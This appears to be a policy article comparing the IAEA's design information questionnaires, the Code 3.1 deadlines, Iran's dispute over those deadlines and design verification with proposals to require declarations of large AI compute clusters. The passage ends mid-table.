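# Nuclear Design Questionnaires and Facility Agreements as Models for Declaring AI Compute Clusters

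## Site-specific declarations and the proposal to use them for AI data centers

A site-specific declaration is a government's description of one plant, given to an international inspectorate so that inspectors know what they should find there. Inspections under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties start from these declarations. For a nuclear facility, the state fills in a design information questionnaire (DIQ), a form covering the plant's purpose, layout, equipment and flow of material, and negotiates a separate document on how inspectors will work there. For a chemical site, the state files a declaration and, in many cases, negotiates a facility agreement. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed applying parts of this practice to the large data centers where companies train and run AI models.

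The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), established in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, include on-site inspections, nuclear material accounting, physical measurements and verification of a facility's design (US Department of Energy, 2021). In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

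The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the corresponding work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. Its inspectors have watched states destroy their stockpiles and the plants that made them. They also visit ordinary chemical factories whose products could be used to make weapons. These factory visits are the closer parallel to inspecting a data center, because the factories make legal goods, usually belong to private companies and have trade secrets to protect.

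### Three layers of rules

Both systems have the same hierarchy of rules: a treaty, then general implementing rules, then a document for a single site.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges every state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains that these agreements follow a common model, INFCIRC/153. Each agreement has subsidiary arrangements, which set out how the state and the agency will carry it out. Their general part covers the whole state and includes Code 3.1, which sets when design information is due. A facility attachment for each plant sits below the general part. For chemical weapons, the corresponding levels are the Chemical Weapons Convention, its Verification Annex with procedures for each category of site, and the facility agreement.

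The division lets a factory add a production line without anyone reopening a treaty, and it keeps the details of the plant out of a public text. But the upper layers have little effect without the lower ones, as the case of Saudi Arabia illustrated around 2020. The country had a safeguards agreement and an old form of protocol that suspends most safeguards measures for states with very little nuclear material. According to Hiroshima for Peace, it would have to give up the protocol and conclude subsidiary arrangements before importing fuel for its first research reactor. Until then, the IAEA could not carry out design information verification (DIV), the on-site comparison of a plant with its declared design.

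| Job | Nuclear (IAEA) | Chemical (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the site | Design information questionnaire | Declaration of the site |
| Verify the description | Design information verification | Initial inspection |
| Fix inspection procedures | Facility attachment | Facility agreement |
| Record changes | Revised design information; amended attachment | Updated declaration; amended facility agreement |

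The IAEA treats design verification and inspection as different activities. Routine inspections check what a state has reported about its nuclear material. In design verification, according to a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), inspectors examine the plant itself to confirm that the state described it correctly and completely and that nobody has misused it. Both activities fail if the description is out of date. After the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency's Director General asked Iran for updated questionnaires for the affected facilities, among other steps to restart safeguards, as the IAEA (2025) reported to its Board of Governors.

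### What a large AI data center contains, and who runs it

The basic component is the AI chip, a processor designed for the arithmetic that neural networks use. Each server holds several chips, together with ordinary processors and memory. Servers fill racks, and a fast network links the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Chips linked this way form a compute cluster, and one data center may hold several clusters. Storage units hold the training data and the models. The rest of the building supplies electricity and removes heat.

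The largest AI data centers use enough chips and power to be conspicuous. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that if trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of the largest nuclear power plants. Belfield lists developments that would invalidate this extrapolation, such as better algorithms or training spread over many sites.

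It is not obvious who would sign a declaration for an AI data center, because anywhere from one to five companies can fill the roles involved. A landowner may lease the plot to a building owner, who builds the halls and provides power and cooling. A cluster operator installs and connects the chips and controls the software that assigns them to users. A tenant leases the building or computing capacity inside it and, depending on the lease, may be the cluster operator or one of its customers. The model developer trains or runs an AI model on the chips.

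The owner of a data center building can read the electricity meter and provide the floor plan but may not know what the machines are computing. The cluster operator knows how many chips there are, how they are networked and who has reserved them. Often only the developer knows which model is being trained. A government that wanted a complete declaration would therefore have to collect information from several firms, some of them abroad.

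The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* emphasizes the role of firms that supply computing power. In one scheme it discusses, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider confirms the notification before granting access to the chips. The brief also warns that developers can avoid location-based checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

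### Who has proposed the transfer, and of what

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to apply the agency's tools to AI. It lists 24 verification tools, with their purposes and technical specifications, grouped by the three streams of information that the IAEA compares when it assesses a country: what the state reports, what the agency collects in the field, and everything else, such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent in the development of models and in the supply of computing power. She then judged feasibility by how hard the tool would be to build, whether it needs several states to cooperate, which parties would want it and be able to run it, and whether it could be working within about a year.

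Krawec's main text rates three tools. She rates a shared database of public information about AI high, because independent researchers could build one without anybody's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers in the middle, because it depends on their goodwill. The third tool is a "hardware inventory report" for data centers, adapted from the physical inventory listing, an itemized account of all nuclear material at a site. She calls this idea conceptually sound but rates it low because no existing authority could compel a company to file the report. These ratings are one analyst's judgments.

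*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, suggests that checks similar to the IAEA's design verification, including visits during construction, could help ensure that nobody builds a data center with hidden rooms for an undeclared cluster. Mauricio Baker's earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), gave two reasons for the nuclear practice: to keep states from designing plants in which violations are easy to hide, and to let the agency plan inspections on accurate information. The 2025 proposal unfortunately leaves out the second, although a site document would be most useful for planning inspections. It also lists the checks among supplementary measures, which the paper treats as less robust than its six main layers of verification (security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors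 such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that relies far more on declared sites. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward such systems. Every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a facility declared to a new technical body, and governments would file a register of the chips and their connections. Scher and colleagues cite as one precedent the 97 chemical weapons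 production facilities that states have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The threshold is so low that a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized machine, exceeds it. If this results in too many sites to monitor, the proposal allows the technical body to require a state to consolidate them. This is a bolder step than the precedents suggest, because nuclear and chemical inspectorates have mostly had to accept facilities where they already were.

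Two other proposals are closely related. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors visiting declared data centers to examine chip logs and training records. It cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as the main precedent for close inspection of hardware. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor individual firms and clusters, with trial audits of data centers as the last stage of its development.

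The proposals take a stock list, a building check, declared addresses and seals from the older regimes, but they include little about the document that would combine these at a single site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would finish later, and they note that the NPT likewise left each country to settle its inspection arrangements with the IAEA.

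### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the IAEA before the US Senate in May 2023 as a precedent for regulating AI (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). Objections followed within weeks. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree that a danger is credible and what it is, and that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. Digital Watch's summary of the article, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, adds that private companies dominate the field and that AI is too intangible to safeguard like nuclear material. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, thought the comparison was distorting the whole conversation about regulation.

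Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the fullest case against the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most consequential use of nuclear fission is a weapon. AI also has no input that a few states can withhold from the rest. They call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", and such a cartel needs a material like plutonium to control. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number anyone needs. The advantage from AI also grows by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

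Belfield had answered some of these objections in advance. He grants that a trained model is intangible, but training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy, which an agency can monitor. He also notes that the goods on the nuclear export-control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Agreement about the danger is still missing, but he expects tests of new models to supply the evidence.

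The objection about withholding inputs matters less for site declarations than Horowitz and Kahn suppose. Declarations can work even if chips are obtainable, as long as large clusters are hard to hide, and clusters of several gigawatts probably are. The objection regains its force if small clusters become sufficient for dangerous work, because even an excellent description of one site is no help with an undeclared one.

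The harder problem is that AI chips are general-purpose. Nuclear inspectors learn most of what they need by confirming that all the declared material is in place, but confirming that all the declared chips are in the declared racks would not show whether they are forecasting the weather or training a prohibited model. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute. They think it would be possible within about five years of serious effort, and the scheme they outline relies on purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that all sides have checked. An accurate site description would show inspectors where that hardware has to go, but would not replace it.

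Krawec replies to the sceptics by assessing tools one at a time and taking no position on the institution. She observes that rejections of an "IAEA for AI" usually concern the organization as a whole, citing differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. Those differences don't show whether a given tool would work. Her argument is fair, and it plainly succeeds for her database of public information. It succeeds only partly for declarations, because her own low rating for the hardware inventory comes from the lack of an institution to demand it. A national regulator could fill some of that gap. Belfield's plan, for example, starts with domestic reports and audits of data centers, well before any international agency exists.

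No government or international body appears to have adopted site-specific declarations of this kind for AI data centers as of October 2026. The United States took a partial step in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board offers its reporting scheme as independent advice, not UN policy.

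## What the nuclear design questionnaire asks, and when answers are due

The design information questionnaire expands a short list in INFCIRC/153, the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT. In paragraph 43 of that text, the IAEA requires each state to provide four kinds of information about a facility:

- its identity, meaning its general character, purpose, nominal capacity, location and business address;
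- its general arrangement, including the form, location and flow of nuclear material and the layout of the main equipment that handles it;
- features that matter for accounting, containment and surveillance, such as walls, seals and cameras that help to show whether anyone has moved material;
- the procedures by which the operator accounts for material, measures its flow and takes a physical inventory.

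Paragraph 44 adds the people responsible for accounting and the health and safety rules that inspectors must follow.

Paragraph 8 allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs to carry out its responsibilities, and limits information about a facility to the minimum necessary for safeguarding the nuclear material. A state and the agency could disagree about what the minimum is, but paragraph 46 provides a usable test by listing what the agency does with the answers. The agency uses them to divide the plant into material balance areas, choose the points where inspectors will measure material, set the timing of inventories, decide which records and reports it needs, and select places for seals and cameras. A question that helps with none of these tasks is hard to justify. The results go into the subsidiary arrangements, so an error in the questionnaire can carry over into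 the inspection plan.

### The reactor form, group by group

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issues separate versions of the questionnaire for different types of plant. The reactor version, ONR's *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), has 59 questions in nine groups. Operators may leave out questions that do not apply. Many answers are drawings, which operators attach with reference numbers.

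The questionnaire starts with twelve general questions. The operator gives the plant's name and address, and names the owner and the operator on separate lines, each as a legally responsible person. There are no lines for other companies, so an AI data center run by five companies could not name them all. The operator then describes the plant's main features, purpose and status, which can be anything from "planned" to "decommissioned for safeguards purposes". If the plant is not yet running, the operator adds dates for construction, commissioning and operation. The operator also gives the plant's normal working hours, including the number of shifts and of days per year. Inspectors who know that a plant works only by day have a reason to ask about activity at night.

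The general group also requires two sets of drawings. The first shows the layout inside the fence, including structural containment, entrances, laboratories, storage and waste areas, and nuclear material routes. The second maps the surroundings, including roads, railways and buildings. The last general question covers the staff who account for material and deal with the agency, and the answer should include an organization chart if possible.

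The next nine questions cover the reactor's type and output, the number of units, the coolant, the range of uranium enrichment in the core, and whether the plant refuels "on load", meaning while the reactor is running. The refueling answer affects the whole inspection plan, because staff at an on-load reactor can remove fuel at any time, while other reactors have to shut down first, which is hard to hide.

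The questions about fuel are detailed. For each type of fuel element, the operator gives the dimensions, the quantity of nuclear material, the number of pellets and the thickness of the cladding (the metal casing around the fuel). The operator also explains how staff identify each item and which unit they count in their accounts, usually a single element or an assembly of many elements. Finally, the operator states whether staff can exchange elements within an assembly and whether they expect to do so routinely. If they can, counting whole assemblies does not prove that all the fuel is there.

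For the flow of material, the operator supplies a diagram with the measurement points and gives the range of quantities held under normal operating conditions in the fresh fuel store, the core, the spent fuel store and anywhere else. The stock on a particular day goes in separate accounting reports, which states send to the agency within 30 days after the end of any month in which the stock changed. A reactor can therefore refuel many times without making its questionnaire wrong. This separation may be the form's most useful feature for anyone who wants to describe a data center, where the contents change far more often than the building.

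The twelve questions on handling concern the equipment that could move or alter fuel. The operator attaches drawings of the stores, the refueling machines, the core and the reactor vessel, including every opening in the vessel. The operator also gives the neutron flux in the core, the minimum time that spent fuel cools before shipment, and the radiation dose one meter from the fuel. If the site has testing areas, the operator lists their major equipment, such as hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive objects by remote control) and tools for stripping and dissolving fuel. For the only question in a separate group, the operator provides a flow diagram of the coolant.

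Only two questions deal with protection and safety, one on basic measures against theft or attack and the other on the safety rules inspectors must obey. Inspectors' rights, including where they may go and how often, come from the safeguards agreement and the facility attachment, not the form.

The accounting group has only three questions but probably takes the most work. The operator describes the ledgers, the original records behind each entry, the language of the records, where staff keep them, and who may authorize a correction, and attaches a specimen of every form in use. One question has 15 items, which the operator answers for each measurement point. They include the location, the containers, the sampling method, the accuracy of the instruments, and how often staff calibrate them. An operator with 20 measurement points would therefore give 300 answers to that question.

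The last two questions cover the end of the plant's life. The operator gives the closing dates and a decommissioning plan, including how staff will remove the nuclear material and either remove essential equipment or make it inoperable.

### Why a reprocessing plant gets different questions

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates out the uranium and plutonium. ONR's *Reprocessing Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) has 38 questions, 21 fewer than the reactor form. The first 12 are almost the same on both forms, but the technical questions are very different because the material is different. Inspectors at a reactor can count fuel assemblies, but dissolved fuel is a liquid in tanks and pipes, and the only way to know the quantity is to measure it, which always involves some error.

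The operator has to say where material can stick in the equipment during normal running. Engineers call this material hold-up. Under another question, the operator describes how staff wash out the equipment, how they make sure that vessels are empty, and how they calculate the residue where cleaning is impossible. The operator must also provide eight items of information for each waste stream, including its sources, uranium and plutonium content, and quantity per year, and explain how staff estimate unmeasured losses.

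Each measurement point has 19 items instead of 15. The additional items include random and systematic errors and the method for combining them. Another question, which is not on the reactor form, covers the plant's overall limit of accuracy, including the figure for material unaccounted for (the difference between the quantity in the books and the quantity staff find in a physical inventory).

ONR's *Separate Storage Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) is the simplest of the three, with 31 questions. A store does not transform anything, so the operator describes its capacity, how staff position the items, the range of stock each area is designed to hold, and how often material arrives and leaves. AI chips are also separate, countable items, so for hardware alone, a data center resembles a store more than a reprocessing plant.

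A US version of the IAEA's *Reprocessing Plants* form carries a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, which estimates that each response takes 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work for one person. A reprocessing plant is one of the more complicated types of plant, so this figure should not be used as an average for all facilities. The IAEA writes on the form that the document is meant both to obtain the information and to provide a checklist for the inspectors who examine it.

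For a plant that takes years to build, 360 hours is a small burden, and it stays small in the US because the operator does not have to start again whenever the equipment changes. Under the federal regulation on facility information, as FindLaw reproduces it, plant owners make a first submission detailed enough for officials to draft the facility attachment, then report modifications separately.

### Designs that the state keeps at home

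Detailed drawings of a nuclear plant are valuable to competitors and could help someone attack or copy the plant. The British reactor and reprocessing forms are marked highly confidential, to be sent only if the recipient signs for them. INFCIRC/153 provides stronger protections for the most sensitive information.

If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, paragraph 8 allows it to ask the agency to examine that information on the state's own premises. The state then does not have to send a copy to Vienna, but it must still show the agency the design and keep the documents available so that the agency can readily examine them again. The text contains no procedure for the agency to overrule the state's choice. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), the agency's model text for implementing safeguards, adds that inspectors may mark a document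 to record that they have examined it, which should make it harder for the state to produce a different one at the next visit.

This is a sensible compromise, but an inspectorate without a copy cannot check a drawing against new satellite images at its headquarters. If the state stops admitting inspectors, the inspectorate also loses access to the description.

A company may also want to hide part of its process from inspectors on site. Paragraph 46 allows a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step if the state requests one. Inspectors can then account for what enters and leaves the area without studying the process inside. In the United States, a plant owner may propose such an area when submitting the facility information. The owner must also explain any need to manage inspectors' access to protect proprietary or classified information.

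Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take every precaution to protect the confidential information it receives. The agency may share this information only with staff who need it for their safeguards duties and, to the extent necessary, with the Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the agency. The agency may publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The model arrangements limit these summaries to approximate totals of nuclear material and a list of facilities with facts such as a reactor's purpose, nominal power and location.

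### Deadlines under Code 3.1

INFCIRC/153 sets deadlines only in general terms. Paragraph 42 requires the state to provide design information for existing plants during its discussions with the agency on the subsidiary arrangements, and for new plants as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. Paragraph 45 requires notice of relevant modifications far enough ahead for the agency to adjust its procedures. The exact deadlines are in Code 3.1, and the current ones appear on pages of the IAEA model text dated July 1992.

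| Code | What the state provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1 | Completed questionnaire for an existing facility | Within 60 days of the safeguards agreement's entry into force |
| 3.1.2 | Preliminary design information for a new facility | As soon as anyone decides to build it or to authorize construction, whichever is earlier |
| 3.1.3 | Further information as the design develops | Early in project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning |
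| 3.1.4 | Completed questionnaire based on preliminary construction plans | As early as possible, and at least 180 days before construction starts |
| 3.1.5 | Completed questionnaire based on the plant as built | As early as possible, and at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives |
| 3.1.6 | Proposed significant changes | As soon as the decision to modify the facility |
| 3.1.7 | Significant changes as built | As soon as possible after completion |
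| 3.1.8 | Other changes | With the first inventory change report after completion |

A plant under construction when the agreement enters into force counts as existing, so its questionnaire is due within 60 days. If a state cannot complete most of these submissions in time, it can agree on a later date with the agency. Shorter rules cover places that hold nuclear material but are not facilities, such as a site using a small quantity. The state must report a change there within 30 days after it occurs.

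The state tells the agency about a significant change to a plant before making it, and sends the as-built details afterwards. What counts as significant depends partly on the list of changes in the plant's facility attachment. The state reports other changes without advance notice, in its next regular report on stock. That report is due only after the stock has changed, so if a plant moves no material for several months, its description could be out of date for just as long.

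The US regulation is more precise about notice. The owner must inform the NRC at least 180 days before starting any type of modification described in the plant's license, although the NRC can accept less notice in an emergency. A fixed period is easier to enforce than a duty to report a "decision", since a company can nearly always claim that it has not finally decided. But six months' notice, though reasonable for a nuclear plant, could delay ordinary work in a business that replaces its equipment quickly.

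### The rule before 1992

Until 1992, Code 3.1 set only one deadline for new facilities. The state normally had to submit design information at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive its first nuclear material. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), an opinion for the Board, notes that this deadline had been acceptable for about 22 years before the Board changed it.

Suppose a government decides in January 2027 to build a reactor, starts construction in January 2030 and delivers the first fuel in January 2036. Under the old rule, it could wait until July 2035 to send any design information. Under the modified rule, it must send preliminary information in January 2027, a full questionnaire by July 2029, before construction starts, and the as-built version by July 2035.

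The old deadline gave the agency six months to prepare for a nearly finished plant. By then, moving a wall or adding a place for a camera is expensive. The Legal Adviser warned that without early visits to a reactor under construction in Iran, the agency would also find it harder to rule out built-in "diversion pathways". Early information also lets anyone watching by satellite tell a declared building site from an undeclared one. Under the old rule, a government could spend years building a secret plant and still correctly claim that no declaration was due.

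The agency had to agree on the modified rule with each state, so it did not bind every country at once. In 2009, more than 60 states with little nuclear material still had protocols based on the old standard text, and 27 parties to the NPT had no safeguards agreement in force. So none of these states was yet bound by a similar rule.

### Iran's return to the old rule

Iran accepted the modified code in a letter of 26 February 2003. In a letter of 29 March 2007, it said it would return to the old version. The agency's Director General answered the next day. The agency maintained that neither side could suspend or amend the subsidiary arrangements alone.

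At the time, the dispute centered on two projects. Iran had not updated the design information for the IR-40, a heavy-water research reactor at Arak, and had submitted none for a power plant at Darkhovin, although officials had publicly announced that the government would build it. Iran also argued that inspectors had no justification for visiting a reactor in early construction if its design information was not yet due. The Legal Adviser rejected this argument. Code 3.1 governs when a state submits design information, while the agency's continuing right to check that information on site comes from the safeguards agreement.

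Iran's explanations have changed over the years. *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*, an article in South Asian Voices, describes two of them. One was that parliament had never ratified the code, so it did not apply to the enrichment plant near Qom. The other, from an Iranian official in 2011, was that the code was "merely a suggestion". In a note published by IRNA (2014), Iran said that it had applied the modified version voluntarily from 2003 and had suspended it in response to UN Security Council resolutions that it considered illegal.

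Iran also based an argument on the 2015 nuclear deal, known as the JCPOA, in which it had promised to implement the modified code as one of several transparency measures. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped implementing the code on 23 February 2021. In the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), which the IAEA circulated at Iran's request, Iran argued that the code was a voluntary measure beyond the safeguards agreement, and that paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal entitled it to stop once the other parties had failed to keep their commitments. Iran added that it had given the agency general information about its plans for new facilities and would send the rest "in due time".

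### How good the legal arguments are

The agency has the better argument on whether Iran could withdraw on its own. INFCIRC/153 provides for changing the subsidiary arrangements by agreement between the state and the agency, and the model text specifies an exchange of notes, so a letter from one side is not enough. The texts don't support the ratification argument either, since neither makes such changes depend on a parliamentary vote.

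Iran had already accepted the code in 2003, which weakens the argument from the 2015 deal. Even if the deal's collapse ended the promise Iran made in it, the 2003 acceptance would still stand unless the 2007 letter had validly cancelled it. The dispute therefore again depends on whether Iran could withdraw on its own.

Iran has a stronger case on how serious the violation is. The Legal Adviser found its conduct inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements, but thought it difficult to conclude that following the old rule in itself breached the safeguards agreement. The agreement requires information only "as early as possible", and for 22 years everyone had treated the old deadline as compatible with that. He did, however, regard Iran's refusal to let inspectors verify the IR-40 as inconsistent with the agreement itself. He also noted that "non-compliance" has no special legal definition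 and does not oblige the Board to take any particular action.

Some lawyers have doubted whether subsidiary arrangements bind a state. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarizes an exchange between James Acton, who considered them contracts between the agency and the state, and Dan Joyner, who thought they might have no legal force. Joyner's view is hard to reconcile with the text of INFCIRC/153, which says that the parties "shall" make these arrangements and relies on them to settle essential matters, such as where routine inspections happen. If the arrangements had no legal force, much of the inspection system would depend on voluntary cooperation.

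A second source of obligation is Security Council resolution 1929, which in 2010 required Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including by applying modified Code 3.1. Western governments regard this and earlier resolutions as back in force, but Iran does not. In a September 2026 note, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران* (2026), Iran said that reviving the resolutions had no legal basis and that some permanent members of the Council agreed. Whether resolution 1929 still binds Iran therefore depends on a separate dispute that the agency's lawyers cannot settle.

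The agency's language has become firmer since the opinion of 2009. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June, the Director General wrote that Iran's failure to implement the code was contrary to the safeguards agreement as well as to resolutions of the Board and the Security Council. Whichever reading is correct, the history shows the risk of putting a deadline in a document below the treaty. Such a document is easy to update, but a state that ignores it can claim that it has kept to the treaty.

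### The position at the end of 2026

Iran was still not implementing the modified code. In the June report, the IAEA called Iran the only state with significant nuclear activities under such an agreement that was not doing so. As a result, the agency had received no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran had publicly announced. Iranian officials had said in June 2023 that they had chosen sites for several of these reactors, and in November 2023 that excavation for one of them, the IR-360, would begin within days.

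On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, stressing that Iran was legally obliged to implement the modified code and provide all necessary design information, including preliminary designs (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). That step followed from the Board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance, which was based on undeclared nuclear material and activities rather than Code 3.1, although Western governments complained about the code at the same meeting. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with its allies, said that Iran was developing new facilities while failing to apply the code. In a statement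 from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU insisted that Iran could not suspend the code unilaterally.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began its attacks that day. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design at the plant or elsewhere, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. In November the agency still had not seen the design and did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attacks stopped the visit, but they do not explain why the agency learned of the plant only one day before it was due to inspect it, which the modified code should have prevented.

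Iran's newest argument goes beyond Code 3.1. In its September note, Iran argues that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and rejects the Director General's view that a state can never suspend it. In November, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that Iran had told the agency inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended. China and Russia supported a similar condition in a joint statement with Iran, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026), a report by Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster linked to Hezbollah.

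Inspectors worked at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June 2026, where they examined recently updated questionnaires for its three units, and they returned in September. They had no access to Iran's other declared facilities, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article on the November report, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The Director General was asking for "incremental steps" to bring the inspectors back.

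## How inspectors verify a declared design

A completed questionnaire contains claims about a plant, which the IAEA checks on paper through a design information examination and on site through design information verification (DIV).

### Reading the design and visiting the plant

INFCIRC/153 covers this work in three short paragraphs. Paragraph 46 lists the purposes for which the agency examines design information. Paragraph 47 requires the agency to examine the information again when operating conditions change and, even if the plant has not changed, when safeguards technology develops or the agency has learned something from applying its procedures. Paragraph 48 allows the agency, in cooperation with the state, to send inspectors to verify the information for the purposes listed in paragraph 46.

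The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes between examining design information and verifying it. An examination should determine whether the state has provided all the descriptive and technical information needed to design a safeguards approach for that facility. Verification should establish that the information is correct and complete. A full set of drawings would pass the examination even if one wall was in the wrong place, and only a visit would reveal the mistake. A visit can also reveal a door that is missing from the drawings.

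An examination can reveal what a declared design leaves out. In November 2022, Iran announced that it would start using a second large building, B1000, at its Natanz enrichment plant. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), a report of 22 November, the updated questionnaire gave no new information about the number or type of cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) planned there. The agency used older design information, which gave B1000 the same general design as its neighbor, with up to 18 cascades in each enrichment unit. Iran had mentioned eight units, so the building could hold as many as 144 cascades. Inspectors who visited on 20 November found that installation in B1000 had not begun, so there was still time to ask for the missing details.

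Inspectors verifying a design also have wider access than those on a routine inspection. Once the subsidiary arrangements are in place, routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and look at the accounting records. Paragraph 48 has no such restriction, which makes sense because one purpose of studying the design is to choose those points. INFCIRC/153 also limits the time spent on routine inspections, for example to an average of 50 person-days per year for each reactor, but sets no limit for design verification. A similar division could suit a data center, with a broad right to check the building occasionally and a narrower right to check inside it frequently.

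### From the building site to decommissioning

The agency keeps its right to verify a design until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned for safeguards purposes. Inspectors compare different things with the declaration at different stages of the plant's life. A reprocessing plant is the clearest example, because people lose access to much of it once it starts operating.

During construction, inspectors compare the unfinished building with the drawings, checking the position and thickness of walls, the routes of pipes, and the openings for pipes between rooms. Builders set some of the pipes in concrete. After the pour, an inspector can see where a pipe enters and leaves a wall, but not whether it has a branch inside that could carry plutonium solution somewhere else. People can enter the rooms around the main process tanks until the first spent fuel arrives, but radiation then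 keeps everyone out, possibly for decades. Inspectors can therefore learn more from one visit in the right week than from many later ones, provided the agency knows the construction schedule. This is a practical reason for the early deadlines in Code 3.1.

**Commissioning.** The agency initially verifies that a new plant matches the state's declaration. At a reprocessing plant, the tanks need particular attention because the operator will later calculate how much plutonium a tank holds partly from the volume of liquid. If the declared volume is wrong, every later balance will be wrong too. Operators can test tanks and pipes with water or other harmless liquids before any nuclear material arrives, so inspectors can watch the calibration up close.

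While a facility is operating, inspectors visit periodically to confirm that the design information and the safeguards approach based on it are still valid. They cannot look inside the walls again, so they concentrate on what could have changed, such as equipment, accessible pipework and the way staff run the process.

When an operator modifies a facility, inspectors check that it has made the change described in the revised questionnaire and no other. This may take several visits. At Natanz, for example, Iran was moving its centrifuge research into a separate part of an existing hall. On 7 February 2023, inspectors confirmed that the operator had cleared space for new feed and withdrawal equipment. Two weeks later, they found that work on the infrastructure for 18 research cascades was progressing.

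Inspectors confirm that the operator has carried out the decommissioning plan from the questionnaire. Waste from dismantled buildings may also have to stay under safeguards. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2025) gives the example of a fuel factory that plans to dismantle an old building. The operator learns that the waste would contain enough uranium to remain under safeguards, which would defeat the purpose of the plan. The operator then works with the agency on a process that leaves less uranium in the waste and lets inspectors measure the concentration independently.

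### The essential equipment list

Inspectors cannot check every valve in a large plant on every visit, so during the design examination the IAEA draws up an essential equipment list, which it defines as the equipment, systems and structures essential for the operation of a facility. Each plant has its own list, covering items that can affect whether the plant runs, what it does, how much it can do and how much material it holds. For a reprocessing plant, the list would presumably include the machine that cuts up the fuel, the vessel where it is dissolved and the equipment that separates the plutonium.

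With such a list, inspectors can judge how close a plant is to operating without relying on how busy it looks. The plant cannot run if an essential item is missing. If an unexpected item appears, the plant may be able to do something the state has not declared. The IAEA's report of 28 February 2023, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, contains several findings of this kind, although it does not present them as checklist results.

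| Facility in Iran | What inspectors found in February 2023 | How close it was to operating |
|---|---|---|
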